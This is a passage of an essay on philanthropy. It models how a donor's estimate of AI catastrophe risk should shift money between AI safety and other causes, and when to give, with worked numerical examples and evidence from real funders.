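Spending is therefore proportional to scale raised to the power 1/η. Cutting p tenfold cuts AI's scale tenfold, which divides the ratio of AI money to rival money by 10^(1/η). This divisor is 100 when η is 0.5, 10 when η is 1, and about 3.2 when η is 2. If the budget was evenly split before the cut, AI's share falls to about 1%, 9% or 24%, respectively.

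An η of 1 means logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good. Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does twice the good implies an η of about 0.7. The budget moves less when η is higher and returns fall more steeply, because taking a little money out of AI quickly raises the value of what's left, so the donor soon has no reason to take out more.

The effect also depends on the starting split. With logarithmic returns, a donor who gave AI 80% of the money when the estimated risk was 10% should still give it 29% if the estimate falls to 1%.

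The formula never reduces AI's share to zero because it makes the first dollar to any cause infinitely valuable, which is a flaw at small budgets. In Jones's model of the American economy, the first dollar has a finite value, so the best safety budget is zero once the risk is low enough. At high funding levels, Rethink Priorities stops giving money to a fund once the fund's diminishing-returns factor reaches zero, so an AI fund at that limit would receive no more money if p were higher.

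What other donors do can matter more than η. Suppose others give $400 million to AI and $400 million to a rival cause, and one donor has $200 million to divide between the two. With logarithmic returns, an even split is best when p is 10%. If p falls to 6.7%, the ideal total for AI is $400 million, which the others already supply, so this donor should give AI nothing. If p rises to 15%, the donor should give AI the whole $200 million. A smaller donor would go from giving AI nothing to giving it everything over an even narrower range of p. Diminishing returns therefore soften the response to p mainly for a donor who provides most of a field's funding, or for a group of donors who revise their estimates together.

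### Budgets that money can't leave

If a funder keeps a separate budget for each worldview, a lower estimate of AI risk moves money only within the budget that pays for AI work. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI and $65 million to biosecurity. Suppose that this split was right for its estimates at the time, that returns are logarithmic, and that the $416 million has to stay in those two fields. A tenfold fall in the estimated AI risk would then cut AI to $146 million and raise biosecurity to $270 million, while malaria nets and hen welfare would get nothing extra. Biosecurity would have to absorb about four times its previous funding, so a sensible funder would probably save some of the money. A tenfold rise would cut biosecurity to about $8 million.

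A commenter on *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* thought that work on existential risks other than AI had already lost most of its money, while funding for global poverty and animals was holding up. The reply was that if a funder puts AI and the other existential risks in one budget and keeps the total steady, any extra dollar for one has to come from another. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity budget doubled in 2025, so the commenter's claim doesn't fit every funder.

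In practice, the risks from AI and pandemics may rise together. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* says that viruses engineered with AI tools could be among the biggest threats to humanity. Suppose a donor puts both risks at 1% and splits the budget evenly, then raises the AI estimate to 10% and, because of such viruses, the pandemic estimate to 3%. With logarithmic returns, AI's share of the budget rises to 77%. It would have risen to 91% if the pandemic estimate had stayed at 1%.

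When a donor adds up scores across worldviews and some of those worldviews imply astronomical stakes, the estimated risk of AI catastrophe, p, has no effect on the choice between AI and global health. The ranking of the catastrophe funds is more sensitive to p. The AI fund gets nothing in the Rethink Priorities walkthrough, but a tenfold rise in p could bring it level with biosecurity and nuclear work.

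If each worldview has its own share of the budget instead, a revision of p can move at most the shares of the worldviews that respond to it. Nash bargaining can reduce the effect further. Suppose one worldview values only AI work and another only malaria nets. A tenfold fall in p makes every possible deal a tenth as good for the AI side, but the agreed budget doesn't change, because rescaling one side's values doesn't affect the Nash bargaining result.

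### What AI does to the value of other causes

Besides raising the value of AI work, a higher p can lower the value of other grants, because a catastrophe would cut short what they achieve. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* discusses this second effect. One commenter objected that it misses the main argument for AI work, which is that AI work outweighs other work even if the value of the other work stays the same. A donor needs to count both effects, which differ greatly in size.

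Raising p from 4% to 40% makes AI work ten times as valuable. If the model also applies an AI discount equal to p, as the launch version of the Rethink Priorities model did, other causes fall from 96% of their full value to 60%, which multiplies their value by 0.625. AI work then becomes 16 times as valuable relative to other causes (10 ÷ 0.625). Raising p from 1% to 10% makes it 11 times as valuable relative to them, only slightly more than the tenfold increase without the discount. The combined factor always equals the ratio of the new odds to the old, where the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), so the discount matters much more when p is high. Raising p from 50% to 90%, for example, makes AI work 1.8 times as valuable and cuts the value of other causes by four fifths.

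The discount also cancels the odd behaviour of the log-odds model. In that model, the value of an AI grant is proportional to p(1 − p), while the discount multiplies the value of other causes by 1 − p, so the value of AI grants relative to other work is proportional to p. If the estimate fell from 90% to 9%, a donor who accepts both the model and the discount would find AI grants ten times less attractive relative to other work, even though the AI grants themselves would have lost only about 9% of their value.

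A cut to 0.625 of the original value is the most this change in p can cause, and it applies only if a catastrophe would wipe out the whole benefit of the other grants. Benefits that arrive before the catastrophe are not lost. In the walkthrough's illustrative figures for GiveWell, 90% of the years of life saved fall within the first five years. If the catastrophe came at the end of year five, only the remaining 10% would be at risk, and a 40% chance of losing it would reduce the expected total by 4%.

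Those dates must refer to when the fund prevents a death, because a child who survives malaria lives most of the extra years long after the first five. A child who would have gained 60 years still gains them if AI makes malaria programmes pointless in year five, but gains only about five if AI kills everyone that year. The table shows how much this difference matters when p rises from 4% to 40% and AI arrives in year five.

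| Other work | Value left at 4% | Value left at 40% | Rise in AI's relative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that pays off only after year five | 96% | 60% | 16 times |
| Malaria nets, if AI kills everyone | 96% | 63% | 15 times |
| Hen campaign with benefits spread evenly over ten years | 98% | 80% | 12 times |
| Malaria nets, if AI ends the programmes but the children live | 99.6% | 96% | 10 times |

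One commenter on the same essay noted that nets last only about three years, and concluded that AI should affect a donor's willingness to buy them only if it arrives within about four years. That's right if the worry is that AI will make nets obsolete, but not if the worry is extinction, because the benefit of saving a child is spread over a lifetime. Better conditions for a hen that lives two years at most deliver their benefit much sooner, at least once the campaign has succeeded.

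Projects whose benefits take years to arrive stand to lose the most value, but the loss varies by project. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* gives the example of cultivated meat. Even if AI designed a cheap way to make it, building the factories would probably take years, and laws, habits and the meat industry could delay it further. Campaigns for better farm conditions would still help animals in the meantime. Research is at greater risk of losing value. A funder who pays for a study of foot sores in farmed chickens may find that AI could soon do the same study for much less, though people might still have to gather the data on the farms.

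AI could make some philanthropic work more valuable. If AI is likely to make factory farming more intensive through some new technology, a campaign to ban that technology becomes more valuable. If AI gives many people the knowledge to make a biological weapon, restricting the ingredients becomes more important.

Another commenter suggested that AI cuts the value of other causes by 50% to 90% without making them useless. Factory farming work that kept 30% of its value might still deserve much less money. The reply was that no single percentage can replace the old rule of thumb, because AI makes some projects more valuable and others less. That is true, but a donor who can't investigate each project still needs some average, and a 70% cut is larger than any plausible p would justify by itself.

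Much of such a cut would come from the chance that AI goes well. A donor might think there's a 40% chance that AI makes today's animal campaigns pointless by ending factory farming. Lowering the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 1% wouldn't lower that 40% and might raise it. So p and the discount can move in opposite directions, and Rethink Priorities was right to separate extinction from AI's other effects in its newer model.

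The older version of the Donor Compass quiz shows how easily people mix them up. The question was how much priority AI risk should get over other causes, but the slider for answering it reduced the value of those other causes. A reader of the Rethink Priorities launch post found this baffling, since 0% looks like the answer of someone who doesn't care about AI risk at all. Someone who thought the slider measured general support for AI work could set it at 80% while believing that p was 10%, and every other fund would then lose eight times as much value as that person's estimate implied.

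Short timelines can also change what a funder buys within a non-AI budget. Under the discount, a funder who cares mainly about the near term should favour fast benefits over slow ones. But Jackson Wagner, whom a reader quotes in the comments on *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, said it would be almost a parody for such a funder to decide that AI is about to transform the world and then rush money into quick improvements in welfare. He thought the funder should try to influence the transformation. The call for proposals on health and AI that Arizona State University describes is a small step in that direction. It excludes new AI tools for particular diseases, and its budget is only 1–3% of what Coefficient Giving has promised to GiveWell's recommendations.

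### Giving now or later

AI may affect the timing of donations more than the choice of cause. In the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson suggest that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing it first. The philanthropist would then spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. MacAskill and Davidson expect that AI workers will by then have removed the hiring problems that stop organisations from growing quickly today.

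For most causes, the probability of catastrophe, p, has little effect on whether investing now and giving later is a good plan. Suppose a donor invests a dollar meant for malaria nets and it grows to $10, but a catastrophe might come before the donor spends it. The expected amount is $9.90 if p is 1% and $9.00 if p is 10%. A donor who is unsure whether investments will grow twofold or a hundredfold can ignore that difference.

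AI safety is different, because money still unspent when dangerous systems arrive can't make them safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* models this problem. In the model, philanthropists decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. If enough research has been done when advanced AI appears, they can spend what remains on whatever good opportunities exist then. Otherwise humanity goes extinct. Spending early protects against AI that arrives early but gives up investment returns. Someone who thinks AI will probably be safe with little research has more reason to wait.

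Even people who agree on p can end up with different giving schedules if they disagree about when the singularity will happen. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* compares two probability distributions for the date. One leads to large initial gifts that shrink quickly, and the other spreads the giving out more. The post recommends recalculating before every gift, since each year without a singularity is evidence about the date.

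MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N argues for 30–50% in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026). Her main reason is that many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow as fast as the large donor's. For example, a donor's $1 billion might be half of all philanthropic funding this year. If the donor waits until it grows to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will have grown to $1 trillion, and the donor's share will be 1%. If impact is proportional to that share, waiting makes the donor's impact 50 times smaller.

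Her figures are invented and favour her side, but her argument also holds with smaller ones. In her model, waiting is better only if the later total is below $20 billion. She also argues that organisations need time to learn and to earn trust, which more money later can't buy. For example, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 in 2019 to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, when some students ran it as a side project. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts of around 100 every year. Funders naturally remember their successes, so this one is weak evidence about early grants in general. But MacAskill also worries that good philanthropy may depend on slow lessons from the real world that AI can't speed up.

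The dispute ultimately depends on p. Replying to a comment on her post, Carol N suggested that MacAskill is relatively less worried about extinction because he thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value. Someone who mainly fears dying in the intelligence explosion should spend before it, but someone who mainly wants to steer towards the best of those futures may see how to do so more clearly once it is under way.

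Over the next few years, this disagreement affects a budget at least as much as a tenfold change in p. A donor with $1 billion who splits every gift evenly between AI and another cause would give AI $25 million by the end of 2029 at MacAskill's rate and $150–250 million at Carol N's, which is six to ten times as much. Under logarithmic returns, cutting p tenfold reduces AI's share from 50% to 9%, a factor of five and a half. Rethink Priorities' rule of thumb is closer to MacAskill's rate. It has donors give at least 2–8% over the whole period before transformative AI and plan to give more later, speeding up if transformative AI doesn't arrive. Forethought thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

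### Whether any funder has changed its budget this way

The Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, came closest to tying its grants to an estimate of AI risk. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) estimated that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control. The fund offered $500,000 for analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. Similar prizes covered the date of AGI's arrival, with a starting estimate of a 20% chance by 2043. The numbers were Nick Beckstead's and not necessarily the whole fund's.

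The FTX Future Fund's team said that learning they were wrong would change how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. By their own account, a change of about twofold would have significantly altered their thinking, and a tenfold fall from 15% would have passed even the threshold for the largest prize. But they didn't say what budget would follow from each threshold. FTX filed for bankruptcy within two months and the team resigned, so nobody found out what the fund would have done.

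Prizes of that size were cheap if the fund would have acted on the answer. The donor in the worked example has $100 million and thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Using the average of 5.5%, the donor would give it all to AI and save an expected 45,100 lives. If the donor could learn the true figure first, they would buy nets if it was 1% and fund AI if it was 10%, saving an expected 51,000 lives. Saving the extra 5,900 lives with nets would cost nearly $30 million. For a donor whose break-even level is far from both estimates, the same knowledge would be worth nothing in choosing between AI and nets.

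Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version of the contest in 2023, awarding $225,000 to six essays on when AGI would arrive and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it arrived by 2070. It received 135 entries and gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 tournament. There seems to be no published case of the contest or the report changing Open Philanthropy's AI budget.

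Holden Karnofsky's earlier change of mind about AI risk probably did move money. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he describes how he came to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously. He had assumed that the relevant experts had strong reasons not to worry, and dropped the assumption as he got to know them. His view mattered a great deal because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to its leaders' individual judgement when choosing causes. The figure he published that year was a forecast of timing, a chance of more than 10% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, according to Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. A donor could accept that forecast and still put the risk of catastrophe at almost any level.

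More recent growth has other explanations. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In a letter, its chief executive attributes this to more capable AI systems, which made safety experiments easier, so that money and talent became the main limits on progress. This could explain the whole increase without any change in p. Under the formula for diminishing returns, with Karnofsky's ratio and a fixed standard for grants, a budget should grow 3.4 times if each dollar becomes about 2.4 times as effective.

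Other causes have grown at the same time, which we wouldn't expect if p alone had caused the shift. GiveWell (2026) had committed over $400 million by the middle of the year, almost as much as in all of 2025, and expected to approach or pass $1 billion.

A shortage of grantmakers can also limit an AI budget. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving routinely hires fewer grantmakers than it plans to. For each unfilled position, millions of dollars meant for AI safety usually go unspent for another year, and a higher estimate of the risk wouldn't get them spent any sooner.
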